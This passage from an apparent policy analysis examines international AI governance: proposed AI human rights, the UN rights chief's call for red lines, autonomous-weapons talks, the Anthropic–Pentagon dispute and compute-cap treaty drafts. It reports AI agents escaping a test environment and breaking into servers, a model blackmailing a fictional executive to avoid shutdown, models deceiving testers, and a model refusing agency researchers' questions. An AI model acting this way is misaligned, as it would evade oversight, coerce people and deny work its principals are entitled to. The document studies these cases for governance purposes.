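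This objection partly applies to his own plan. He would let academics or civil society groups write the first declaration, and he hopes it will influence how courts and expert committees interpret existing treaties. Judges would then be developing the law with help from a text that no parliament had approved. Shany presents his list only as an invitation to democratic debate, but courts could use it before that debate was finished.

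Shany largely accepts the objection that human rights bodies work one victim at a time, which suits AI badly. He proposes that internal or external reviewers regularly monitor companies' human rights policies and take complaints about the policies as well as about individual cases. He offers the EU's directive as a model, so the 2026 cuts to it have weakened this proposal too.

### Harm to everyone and no one in particular

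Suppose 30 million voters use the same AI assistant, and its owner makes it describe the governing party slightly too favourably. If this leads one user in a hundred to vote for the government instead of the opposition, it moves 300,000 votes and shifts the margin between the two sides by 600,000, enough to decide many national elections. Yet each user has only a 1 per cent chance of having been swayed. In an ordinary civil claim, a claimant must show that the harm more likely than not happened to her, so all 30 million would lose, including the 300,000 whose votes changed.

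The right against manipulation would improve users' position because it covers techniques aimed at bypassing people's judgement, so a user might not have to prove that the assistant had changed her vote. But Shany would have courts consider how much harm a technique does and treat trivial harm leniently. The harm here looks trivial if a court considers one user and enormous if it considers all of them, and he does not say which it should do.

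Shany's accountability right offers a better route, because a regulator could test the assistant without waiting for a complaint. That would work against a company acting alone. But if the company had made the change to please the government, the regulator would be investigating something that benefited its own employer.

Courts have faced the same difficulty over climate change, which also harms nearly everyone a little. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights decided that four elderly women were not affected badly enough to sue as individuals. It let their association sue instead, and found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. Associations could bring similar cases about AI. But both chambers of the Swiss parliament later adopted declarations rejecting the judgment, the kind of backlash Shany expects when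 judges extend existing rights.

Power can become concentrated without anyone being wronged, whereas climate change causes physical harm that scientists can measure. For example, a benefits office that decides a million claims a year needs about 300 caseworkers if each claim takes half an hour. If the office automates the decisions and offers everyone a careful one-hour appeal to a human, and 2 per cent of claimants use it, about a dozen people can handle the appeals. Every claimant still has the right to a human decision, as Shany defines it, and may get a faster and fairer answer. But the office has lost nearly all the staff who could have refused an improper order from the minister.

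The seven rights also do not limit ownership. A company could buy most of the world's AI chips without breaching any of them, as long as it explained its models' decisions clearly and compensated everyone it harmed. Limits on that kind of power would have to come from other rules, such as competition law or staffing requirements, which apply before anyone has a complaint.

The right of self-determination comes closer to covering such cases, since a population could plausibly say it had lost that right if its rulers or suppliers no longer needed its consent. But individuals cannot take this claim to the UN Human Rights Committee. In 1990, the Committee decided in a case brought by the chief of a Cree community in Canada that it could hear individuals' complaints only about the rights in Articles 6 to 27.

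## The UN human rights chief's call for red lines

In 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned several times about advanced AI. He asked governments to agree on red lines, meaning uses or capabilities of AI that they would ban outright without weighing the benefits, and to let independent experts check what companies build. He has no power to enforce either request. He can speak about a danger before it has hurt anyone, whereas the UN Human Rights Committee can hear an individual case only when someone claims to be the victim of a violation.

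### Two speeches and a letter

On 7 September Türk opened a Human Rights Council session with a half-hour speech, mostly about wars, repression and poverty, that included a few minutes on AI. According to the UN's automatic transcript, Türk's *HRC63* (2026), he said that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI and that delay in governing it helped only the big technology companies. He shared the fear of people in the industry that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI developers, and those in their supply chains, to agree on red lines. He also wanted independent verification and closer cooperation on security between companies, and he promised to write to them.

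The UN human rights chief spoke two months after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI later said the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full access to one.

Türk sent the promised letter to governments and AI developers on 14 September. In the letter, which the Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* describes at length, he wrote that AI was already causing harm through discrimination, surveillance and automated public services that leave marginalised people behind. He also warned that failures of AI agents could halt essential services. Whole populations might lose drinking water, heating and banking, according to Newsbeast's *ΟΗΕ*, a Greek report of the letter.

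On 19 November, the UN human rights chief talked more about power at RightsX, a Geneva summit on technology and human rights. In the speech, reported by The Straits Times, he said that a select few governed AI in an "almost mediaeval way" and that hardly anyone could check them. He said that people who discuss the chances of AI destroying civilisation should ask who decides which chances to take. He also pointed out that a bottle of milk must go through layers of tests and rules before it reaches a shop. In February, he had already described AI as ultimately a question of power in an interview at a summit in India (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*).

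### What he asked for, and from whom

The speech called for red lines without listing them, and Türk does not seem to have published a list since. The letter was more specific and included a limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own more capable successors.

| Demand | Addressed to | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed red lines | States that host developers or belong to the supply chain | Only the states that agree to them |
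| Independent verification, with access to models, documentation and test environments | Host states | An inspector with legal powers in the host state |
| Human rights due diligence that includes agreed safety standards | Companies now, and host states, which should make it compulsory | Regulators and courts in host states |
| A limit on recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe | Companies | Only the companies, until a state legislates |
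| Reports of serious incidents, and an independent body to investigate them | Host states | That body, once a law creates it |
| No legal personality for AI systems, and identifiable people responsible for what agents do | Mainly states | National courts |

The UN General Assembly created Türk's post in 1993 to promote human rights and talk to governments, but gave it no authority to fine companies or enter their premises. He can investigate and publish findings that embarrass those responsible. In 2016 the Human Rights Council asked his office for a list of businesses involved in Israeli settlements. The office took until 2020 to publish 112 names, and the UN imposed no penalty on any of them. In November 2025 Türk announced a helpdesk on business and human rights for companies that want to improve, according to UN News (2025).

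The office has had no more success in compelling states. In August 2022 it reported that China's treatment of the Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity. Two months later the Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the report. In the September 2026 speech, Türk was still asking China to follow the office's recommendations. He also said that chronic underfunding was endangering the UN's human rights treaty bodies.

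His argument that host states have a "particular obligation" to control their companies goes further than the Guiding Principles. The Human Rights Committee gives him better support. In its 2018 comment on the right to life, which Shany helped to draft, the Committee told states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those that companies based in their territory pose to people abroad. But such comments do not bind states, and the United States has long denied that the civil and political Covenant applies outside its territory. China is not a party to that Covenant, and the United States is not a party to the economic Covenant, so neither treaty binds both of the main host states.

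The chip supply chain would be harder to represent at a UN conference on red lines. The Netherlands, home of ASML, could attend, but Taiwan, home of TSMC, has no seat at the UN.

### The UN bodies that could take it up

The Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, is a set of non-binding promises on internet access, data and AI. Its main result on AI is two new institutions, a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments, which the Assembly founded in August 2025.

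The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals. The UN General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. By September they had produced a preliminary report, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Under its founding resolution, the panel should inform policy but not prescribe it, so it can report that models deceive their testers but cannot recommend a ban.

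The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. It has no power to make rules. Peggy Hicks, a director in Türk's office, opened its session on human rights and human oversight, according to a United Nations transcript. Participants in consultations around the meeting said that states should ban or suspend AI systems fundamentally incompatible with human rights, and that affected communities should help decide where the lines go, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*. The Dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027.

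The General Assembly limited both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, so neither can consider who should command an automated army. The Assembly plans to review the Compact in the session that starts in September 2027. This route could probably not produce an agreed text on red lines before that review, and any such text would be soft law.

Signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a private appeal launched on 22 September 2025 as the General Assembly began its yearly session, sought faster and stricter action. Malay Mail (2025) reported more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates as well as scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. They asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms" (quoted in CoinGeek). Possible red lines included AI control of nuclear weapons,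 mass surveillance, social scoring, and systems that copy or improve themselves without human permission.

When Türk spoke on 7 September, less than four months before that deadline, governments had not agreed on any red lines. In November he said that the world still had no common rules to pace or steer AI. The signatories can claim to have popularized the phrase "red lines", but governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

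### The replies

No frontier developer seems to have answered Türk's letter publicly. Two days before he sent it, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for outside evaluation of AI models, coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), a UN News report. Türk welcomed the proposal as an urgent first step but called it "nowhere near sufficient".

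The two men want some of the same things, but Türk wants host states to give evaluators access by law. Under a voluntary scheme, a company invites evaluators in and can ask them to leave. The Next Web reports that the industry has resisted independent verification.

The two main host governments, the United States and China, responded to Amodei but apparently not to Türk. President Trump and other Republicans opposed a slowdown. According to Newsbeast, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times treated Amodei's essay as a tactic for preserving America's lead, while China's foreign ministry called for cooperation.

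Other governments went further, and in the week of 21 September more than 27 heads of state and government signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which says that AI must remain under human control. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which several civil society groups published that week, welcomed the leaders' call and cited Türk's request for a limit on recursive self-improvement. It also criticised that request because the companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". The groups want governments to set a common threshold that an independent authority can verify. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded to the leaders on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, by demanding immediate limits. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports that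 more than 60 organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, which goes far beyond Türk's request.

### Present harms and possible ones

Türk's appeal covers both present harms, such as software wrongly refusing someone a benefit, and the possible end of humanity. Some human rights campaigners distrust that combination. While states were still negotiating the Council of Europe's treaty, Access Now listed the growing influence of groups focused on existential risk among the threats to rights-based governance, and observed that many of them have "future" in their names. Two groups with such names, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, have signed the statement that cites Türk. Such critics worry that hypothetical disasters will draw political attention away from people already harmed by AI.

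Türk told the Council that AI that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off is too powerful. According to Gizmodo, this appears to refer to an Anthropic experiment that placed 16 models in simulated companies, where one of them, Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail a fictional executive. In the same sentence, Türk mentioned AI that escapes its testing environment, which has really happened. Examples include the Hugging Face attack and Claude's unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, which Anthropic disclosed in July.

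His remedies are also uneven. Verifying what agents can do, investigating incidents and limiting self-improvement all deal mainly with AI that gets out of control, and the headlines in September were about existential risk. These remedies would do nothing for the claimant, who would gain more from a report that Türk's office published on 18 June 2026. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre describes it as a study of states' duties over the whole life of an AI system. According to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, the report recommends public registers of the AI systems that governments use, independent assessments of their effects on rights, and a right to challenge decisions made with their help.

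Still, human rights law can apply to a threat that has not yet caused harm. The Human Rights Committee's standard is that the threat must be reasonably foreseeable. After the break-ins of 2026, an attack by AI agents on a hospital or a water company probably meets that standard. It is much harder to show that human extinction does, because experts disagree so widely about whether and how it could happen. Türk would have a stronger legal case if he relied on the incidents and left the blackmail out.

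### Safer AI in the same hands

Türk describes the concentration of power more bluntly than most diplomats, but his demands mostly concern safety. In his comparison with milk, food rules make the milk safe to drink however few dairies there are. Similarly, a company could meet every demand in his letter and still own an unlimited number of chips. The June report comes closer to addressing dependence. It identifies public procurement as a major gap and would extend due diligence to infrastructure providers, which should include the large cloud companies.

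Two of the letter's demands could make it harder to build a secret loyalty into an AI model, although Türk proposed them for other reasons. Verifiers with access to test environments could examine unreleased models, which the Council of Europe's treaty may not cover. A limit on recursive self-improvement would keep more human researchers involved in building each new model, and some of them might object to a hidden loyalty or report it.

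Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told the July Dialogue that frontier models can deceive people and recognise when someone is testing them, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. This would make verification harder. The letter reportedly calls for verification of what agents can do, whereas the audits Forethought recommends would check whom they obey.

In November Türk suggested giving AI the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its task. Article 21 of the Declaration bases a government's authority on the will of the people, so a model that followed it would refuse to help with a coup. Anthropic tried part of this idea in 2023, when it drew some of Claude's training principles from the Declaration. The break-ins Anthropic disclosed in 2026 suggest that training a model on good principles does not guarantee good conduct. An executive who wanted a loyal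 model could also leave the Declaration out.

A list of red lines could fill some of these gaps. The Global Call's examples of mass surveillance and social scoring would apply to a ruler tightening his control, and governments could add a ban on hidden loyalties. But a ban on mass surveillance would require inspectors to examine police databases, which governments guard at least as closely as companies guard their models.

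Türk asks the host state to provide for verification, so an American body would probably inspect American models. If that body answered to the president, it might catch a company executive who was planning a coup, but it would not protect against a coup by the president.

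## The negotiations on autonomous weapons

The UN has no obvious forum for applying Türk's call for red lines to weapons, because the General Assembly limited its new AI panel and Dialogue to civilian uses. The Council of Europe's treaty also leaves out national defence. Most government talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person deciding on the attack, take place in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The talks began in 2014, and in November 2026 governments agreed to continue them until 2028.

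### Soldiers who refuse

Forethought fears that machines will replace soldiers who might disobey an order to seize power. Such refusals have sometimes decided who governs. In August 1991, the plotters who had detained the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start. Refusal does not always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, but other commanders obeyed.

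Today's autonomous weapons could not replace an army. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but armies have not adopted them widely. A drone that recognises tanks cannot guard a ministry or arrest a member of parliament. The worry about concentration of power is about later machines that could patrol streets and fire on people. Their commander would still need technicians and suppliers, but would need hardly anyone to face a crowd and decide whether to shoot.

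### The right to life, dignity and the laws of war

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life arbitrarily. In peacetime, police may kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. An officer therefore has to judge whether a man is reaching for a gun or a phone, and whether a shouted warning would be enough. In its 2018 comment on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement, in war or peace, unless they have established that using them complies with Article 6. This puts the burden of proof on the state but is not an absolute ban.

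In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, added an argument from dignity: a machine should not have the power of life and death over people, because it cannot understand what a life is worth. Critics answer that an artillery shell also kills people the gunner has never seen. Heyns's supporters can reply that a person decided to fire the shell and can answer for it. Like Shany's argument from dignity, this one will not persuade a government that rejects its premise.

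The laws of war require armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and to spare anyone who surrenders. They also forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A machine might recognise tanks in a desert very reliably, but it is much harder to program it to judge whether destroying one tank justifies the risk to the family in the house next door, because the answer depends on what the commander is trying to achieve that day. It is also hard to hold anyone responsible, because convicting someone of a war crime usually requires proof of intent, and nobody may have intended what the software did.

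These arguments are about protecting the people whom a weapon might kill, and they do not address the weapon's obedience to whoever commands it. Robots that never harmed a civilian could still surround a parliament and keep its members out, and someone plotting to seize power would prefer to do so without firing.

### Ten days a year

The CCW is a framework to which governments add protocols on particular weapons. Its parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, held informal meetings from 2014, and set up a Group of Governmental Experts that first met in 2017. The group's mandate requires it to work and adopt its reports by consensus (United Nations, 2022), so any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision.

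An advantage of the rule is that military powers are willing to take part. In 1995 the CCW's parties agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had put them into wide use, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined that protocol. But no major power had much to lose by giving up blinding lasers.

The expert group agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019 but then stalled. In *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions*, Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, complained that the group's 2022 report contained no prohibitions or regulations, and blamed Russia. In 2023 the parties gave the group the new task of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch government describes this wording as carefully crafted in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. It let governments that opposed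 a treaty help write a text that might become one.

The group held 30 days of formal meetings on the task over the next three years. Its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, an army could not avoid it by promising to keep a person involved.

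Many of the governments involved favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. The November 2024 draft took this approach, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. It prohibited the use of systems that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and required states to check the other systems before use and throughout their working lives.

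The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch told a meeting the following week that the agreed elements require human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and human responsibility, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). Austria's delegate welcomed the agreement but complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. American and Russian diplomats secured the removal of a provision on human verification of targets, according to a Washington Post report relayed by 1news.az in *UN conference fails to agree on ban on "killer robots"*.

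### Whose control?

Human control of a weapon does not prevent one person from controlling too many weapons. Suppose a treaty required a person to approve every attack, and each approval took two minutes. Ten operators loyal to a president could then approve 300 attacks an hour without breaking the rule. Only those ten people could refuse to attack, whereas an army once had thousands who could. To protect against a coup, the treaty would also need rules on how many machines one operator may supervise and who appoints the operators. The elements that In den Bosch listed include no such rules.

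In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It also recommended restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. An army that followed these rules could automate its defences against missiles, but it would still need soldiers or police to fire on a crowd.

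Even if this rule became part of the CCW, it might not apply to a crackdown at home, because the convention covers armed conflicts, which include civil wars but not riots or isolated violence. A government that used armed robots against demonstrators would still have to comply with the right to life. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a copy of a report by the German technology site heise online, says campaign groups have repeatedly complained that the talks have neglected governments' use of such weapons against their own people.

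### The case against new rules

Russia told the September meeting that existing international law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for new bans or restrictions. It added that such weapons could reduce the harm caused by war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Türkiye joined the consensus on the report but opposed a binding instrument and any new legal standard, according to a United Nations transcript.

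Some autonomous weapons may reduce harm, because machines do not panic or take revenge. That is a reason to permit the accurate ones, but not to reject a ban on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The argument that existing law is enough is also incomplete. Russia and Austria both accept that the laws of war apply, but Austria fears that governments will interpret them differently without a common text explaining what human control requires.

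Verification is a more serious problem, and the November reports hardly mention it. An inspector can count mines and watch soldiers blow them up, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that does not only by a software setting, which an army could change on the first day of a war. A ban on designing weapons to target people would be somewhat easier to verify, because inspectors could check the weapons' training data and test records, but governments would have to open some of their most secret programmes to outsiders.

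Since 2012, US defence department policy has required that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. The department can change this policy without the agreement of other countries. According to the Associated Press, the United States and Russia want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons.

### The votes in New York

No single state can block a decision in the General Assembly. The figures below are for its disarmament committee, which votes some weeks before the full Assembly.

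| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | A finished set of elements, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The total has hardly changed while the requests have become more demanding, which suggests that support is solid. The most important change in these non-binding votes was by the United States, which voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two. In 2026 Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

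A government also commits to less by voting for a resolution than by offering to negotiate. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). By August 2026, more than 70 had said so, including 66 parties to the CCW (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a treaty. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

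On the first morning, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. Without consensus the conference could not adopt an agenda, and the president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, moved the discussion behind closed doors. Russia's representative promised "full, positive and constructive support". Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. A year earlier, amid another dispute over observers, the parties had cut their annual meeting to 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

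Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. Early on Saturday, the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. The heise report says the United States had wanted five years instead of two.

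Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement but admitted that one could also see the glass as half empty. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that she also regretted that the parties had not reviewed how well governments follow the existing protocols. The delay over observers had therefore also kept the conference from doing its routine work on mines and incendiary weapons.

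The main argument for staying in the CCW is that an agreement there would include the states that make the weapons. After November, that argument depends on the United States and Russia accepting by 2028 what they have just refused.

### Treaties without the major powers

Governments have twice negotiated weapons bans outside the CCW after its parties failed to agree on one. In 1996 the parties agreed to only modest limits on land mines. Canada then invited states that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines to negotiate one separately, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. When the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, the others refused and went ahead. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. After the CCW's parties failed in 2006 to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, Norway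 led similar talks that produced a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty.

The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions have accomplished a good deal without the United States or Russia. Parties to the mine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The stigma attached to the weapons also affected companies in countries outside the treaties, and in 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them. But the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Russia has used both weapons there. Five of Russia's European neighbours then left the mine treaty after years of membership because they feared Russia, which is heavily armed and outside the treaty. Their withdrawals took effect in the winter of 2025–26.

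The General Assembly offers another way round a veto. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, the Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The 163 states that voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons could adopt a treaty there in the same way.

A treaty made this way would mostly bind countries that buy these weapons. That would still help limit power in some of them, because many governments at real risk of a coup import their arms. A president who wanted robots able to fire on people would have to break the treaty or withdraw from it, and either step would warn his opponents. The treaty would not restrain whoever commands the American, Russian or Chinese armed forces, which are likely to be among the first to have such robots in large numbers.

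### Anthropic and the US defence department

No treaty limits how the American military uses AI, so some limits have depended on its suppliers. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other American companies signed contracts with the defence department worth up to $200 million each. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", while the company insisted on two exceptions.

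*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for the US Congress by Harris and Cho, quotes Anthropic's reasons for two limits on the use of its models. The company said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance of Americans violated fundamental rights. Both limits are narrower than those in human rights law. The first could lapse when models improve. The second covers only Americans, while the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also protects the privacy of foreigners in the United States.

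The talks failed. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, which reached conflicting results.

| | California district court, 27 August | Court of appeals in Washington, 25 September |
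|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Must the company have a bad motive? | Yes, and Anthropic had none | No, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out | No violation |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the California ruling left the department free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but did not allow it to use other powers to punish the company for those terms.

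In Washington, the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found it reasonable for the department to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Under this ruling, the possibility that a machine will refuse can be a lawful reason to remove it, whereas Forethought's account of coups treats people who can refuse as a protection.

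The department's worry has some merit, even from Forethought's point of view. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges also relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory alter it through updates. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version already deployed, and Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. Still, an audit for secret loyalties would look for a supplier's hidden influence over military AI, and an army has good reason to fear such influence whatever the supplier's principles.

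Anthropic's limits no longer constrain the department. By 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. In November a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department no longer used Anthropic's products. Anthropic has challenged the appeal ruling, but even a victory would not force the department to buy from it. Being able to change supplier would protect a benefits office from a dominant software company, but it also lets an army avoid a supplier's limits. A contractual limit would be much harder to avoid if all the leading developers insisted on it, but then a few executives would be deciding what an elected government may do with its army.

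A law would apply to every supplier, and voters can remove the people who write it. Congress could put both limits into a law, and the department could then no longer describe the forbidden uses as lawful. The president could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

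## A treaty that limits computing power instead of listing rights

Chips are easier to inspect than a drone's software. Some AI safety researchers want governments to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, so that nobody can build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They mainly fear that such AI would escape human control and wipe out humanity. The limit would also stop a company or government from building superintelligence in order to rule with it, so it is an alternative to the rights treaties.

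*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft of a treaty that limits computing power. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. The researchers concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

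### Two drafts of a limit

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), used the same basic idea. It proposed to ban AI systems trained with more than a set number of operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Andrea Miotti now runs ControlAI, a campaign group.

| | Miotti's draft, 2023 | Scher and colleagues' draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
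| Training banned above | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of older models |
| Training supervised above | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Existing models above the limit | Banned | Remain in use |
| Chips | States report their own large stocks | Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s goes into a monitored site |
| Who enforces it | States, until they agree on an agency | A council of the United States and China, with a technical body |

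The limit is low by current standards. Even DeepSeek's cheap training run for V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Article II of the treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the article presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Sceptics doubt that there is anything to ban. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to a later article by Miotti, calls runaway AI a persistent trope of science fiction, although it accepts that advanced AI needs regulation. Anyone who agrees will think the cap's drawbacks far outweigh its benefits.

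### Finding the chips and checking their use

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues chose the number partly by working out what a hidden cluster could do. An H100 running at half its capacity performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so 16 of them would reach the supervised threshold in

10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

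or about a week. They would need two years to reach the banned one. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would get there in under three hours. Inspectors could therefore miss a few small clusters for a while, but they could not leave a large one unwatched for an afternoon.

Under the drafters' timetable, monitoring would begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100s, by day 10 for those above 1,000 and by day 100 for those above 100. Satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat of the largest sites. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. Miotti (2026) points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to track the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. For smaller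 clusters, police would need sales records, interviews with technicians and sting operations.

Article V of the draft gives states 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, but the drafters' timetable allows two years for the smallest of these. The drafters estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a banned training run, if someone could assemble them in one place undetected.

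Even if inspectors knew where the chips were, they would still have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running a finished one, which the draft allows. They could use cameras, measure power consumption, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Training currently requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does, so connecting chips with slow cables would let them run models but not train them. If inspectors still could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it would be difficult to tell benign activity from dangerous activity. Rival states have never tried such a system on each other's data centres.

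The draft also bans some research. Each year, better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third. After four years at that rate, 16 chips could reach in nine days the ability that now takes them two years, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller machines. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. States must also stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the work it bans outright. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, but they estimate that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

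### Why inspectors can count chips but not participation

An American and a Chinese inspector who completely distrust each other could still agree that a building contains 8,000 chips, because chips are objects with serial numbers and only a few factories can make them. They would find it harder to agree on whether people in a city can take part in public affairs, as Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees. The article forbids only "unreasonable restrictions", so they would first have to agree on what is reasonable.

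Much of the evidence would also be things that did not happen, such as a candidate deciding not to stand because she feared arrest. Election observers count some things, including turnout and disqualified candidates, but a ruler can improve those numbers without giving up control. By contrast, a government hiding 100,000 chips would also have to hide their electricity supply.

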